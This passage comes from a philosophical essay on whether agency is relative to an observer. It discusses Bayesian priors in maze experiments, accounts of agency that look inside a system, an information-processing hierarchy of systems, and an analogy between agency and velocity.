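A realist might therefore count only results that hold in every reasonable frame. On this view, a system is clearly an agent if it is one in all such frames and clearly not an agent if it is one in none. The thermostat is an intermediate case, because it is an agent in some reasonable frames but not in others.

The maze results illustrate this. An observer who began with a 1 in 1,000 prior that a triangle was an agent would end up 48 per cent sure of it if the triangle headed straight for the magenta balloon, and 99 per cent sure if it took the slow route to the blue balloon. People whose priors differ by this much would disagree about the first path and agree about the second, even though the first looks more purposeful.

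Changing the list of hypotheses is a bigger problem for realists than changing the prior. When Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, for example, they reversed their conclusion about one path. Realists can say that a reasonable observer would have allowed for switching from the start. But they need to say where the list should end, and the bounds above show that including every hypothesis is not an answer.

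When people agree about where they see an agent, that is some evidence that the result is stable, but they might also agree because their minds work alike. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, although behaviour and simplicity don't determine either. They infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. This would not trouble Dennett, who thinks evolution and culture selected our habits of description for their usefulness. That gives us a reason to trust these habits with animals and people, but much less reason to trust them with a kind of system our ancestors never met.

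Even a sensible change of scale can change whether a system counts as an agent. *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, by Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, defines an agent as a system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions, and says explicitly that agency in this sense depends on perspective. An atom could qualify if a theory treats it as a collection of particles, but not if the theory treats it as a single object without parts. An ant and its anthill can both be agents without conflict because they are different systems, but the two descriptions of the atom give different answers about the same system.

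### Accounts that look inside the system

Some researchers want to define agency without an observer. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) distinguishes the summaries an observer makes of a system from those the system makes for itself. In a cell, for example, vast numbers of molecular events produce a few chemical signals, which then control what the molecules do. Horibe and Suzuki call the first step *internal coarse-graining* and the second *downward causation*, by which they mean a constraint on the parts and not a new physical force. In their view, an agent needs both and must also generate its own constraints instead of getting them from a designer.

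| System | Summarises its own state | The summary controls it | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No |
| Image-compressing neural network | Yes | No | No |
| Steam-engine governor | No | Yes, by direct mechanical linkage | No |
| Simple light-seeking vehicle | No | No | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Minimally |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Fully |

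Their main biological example is *E. coli*. A rise in temperature often comes before a loss of oxygen, and the bacterium responds to the warmth by shutting down its respiration genes in advance. When experimenters reversed the relationship between heat and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response, which is good evidence that the anticipation belongs to the bacterium's own organisation. The experiment also resembles Kenton and colleagues' test, with the adaptation happening through evolution.

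The language model and the bacterium get the same answers in the table's two middle columns. They differ because engineers trained the model to meet an outside objective, whereas the bacterium maintains itself. An exact copy of a bacterium that someone had designed and built would presumably fail this part of the definition for the same reason, even though it would behave identically from then on. The definition therefore concerns a system's history as well as its dynamics. Horibe and Suzuki also describe agency partly as a gap between a system's dynamics and an observer's model of them, which reintroduces the observer. They say that the gap reflects a difference in organisation and that better prediction would not remove it, but they acknowledge that their information-theoretic measures are still evaluations from outside.

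*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes a test of a system's mechanism, not a full definition of agency. Class I systems have no memory and only scale their input or add noise to it. Class II systems transform their input by a fixed rule that may use memory. In Class III systems, what the system has done changes the rule itself, and only these systems can be agents. The paper puts classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II. Perhaps the second kind switches on and off at different temperatures, and so must remember its current state.

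The line between Classes II and III is harder to defend. Suppose a system's output is $R=f_\theta(I)$, where $I$ is the input and $\theta$ is a set of parameters that the system adjusts by a rule $\theta'=g(\theta,I,R)$. Described this way, the system is in Class III. But if we count $\theta$ as part of its memory, then $f$ and $g$ together are one fixed rule, and the same system is in Class II. The paper objects to making agency a property of a perspective, yet its test requires someone to decide what is memory and what is rule. A defender could appeal to physical differences, such as the one between a brain's short-lived activity and its lasting connections, but these are usually differences of speed, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

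*A Matter of Time* looks for anticipation, as Horibe and Suzuki do. Many lifeless things have predictable futures, so a system isn't an agent just because an observer can describe it in terms of prediction. On this account, agency begins when a structure inside the system changes how the system interacts with its surroundings before the relevant future arrives. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* adds that only causes inside a system can explain how an action starts.

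These accounts identify real differences between a bacterium and a thermostat. Someone still has to pick out the internal variables that do the summarising or anticipating, but that is true of most of biology, and a biologist who picks the wrong ones can find out by experiment. The accounts can't show that the word "agent" must mean having these differences. Dennett's chess computer would not count as an agent under several of these accounts, yet someone trying to beat it would still do best to assume that it wants to win.

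*Agency in Physics* (2020) takes the opposite view, that agency is a way of describing events while ignoring some of the physical links between them. When a physicist says that an agent compresses a gas, the push might come from a person or from the wind. The agent is whichever system's causes the physicist leaves out. This explains why thermodynamics textbooks can mention agents without mentioning minds. But we can ignore the causes of the wind's push as easily as those of a person's, so the view doesn't explain why anyone would attribute goals to the person and not the wind.

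### Relative and arbitrary

Velocity is the standard example of a quantity that is relative but not subjective. A passenger who walks forwards at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Observers on the train and on the ground also agree on how much faster one passenger is walking than another.

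Agency behaves in the same way when only the prior changes. Suppose two observers use the same mixtures, and differ only in how likely they thought agents were at the start. Then Bayes' rule gives

$$\log(\text{second observer's odds})=\log(\text{first observer's odds})+\text{a constant},$$

where the constant is the difference between their initial log odds. This is the same kind of rule as adding the speed of the train. All such observers also agree on differences. Their odds for an agent are about 104 times higher for the slow route in the maze than for the straight path, whatever they believed beforehand.

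The comparison with velocity begins to fail when the variables change. Velocities can be converted in both directions, but models with different variables can't. A modeller with a detailed model of a system can usually work out what someone with fewer variables would find, but the second person can't work out what the first would find. The comparison is even weaker when the boundary of the system moves, because we can't infer from the fact that a thermostat is not an agent whether the thermostat and the householder together are one.

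Whether one interpretation can be converted into another depends on the case. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The machine that stores heads minus tails partly fits his comparison. For the two pairs of coins considered earlier, the log odds under one reading are always 2.71 times those under the other. But the two readings attribute different beliefs to the machine, since those beliefs imply different chances of heads on the next toss. Dennett rejects Davidson's analogy for a similar reason. Brown and Jones make different predictions about Ella, and no formula converts one set of predictions into the other.

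Agency may be less arbitrary than velocity in one respect, although Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame "arbitrary". The laws of motion work equally well from the train and from the ground, so a physicist picks whichever is convenient. But some frames for agency allow far better predictions than others for the same effort. Physics does specify which frames its laws hold in, however, and no theory of agency yet does anything comparable.

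Being relative to an observer doesn't make a claim subjective either, if the relevant facts about the observer can be measured. One such fact is how many chess positions a person can examine in a minute. Someone might claim that the machine in the Game of Life is an agent for anyone who can examine a few dozen positions but cannot track $10^{13}$ cells. That claim is true or false regardless of what those observers think about it.
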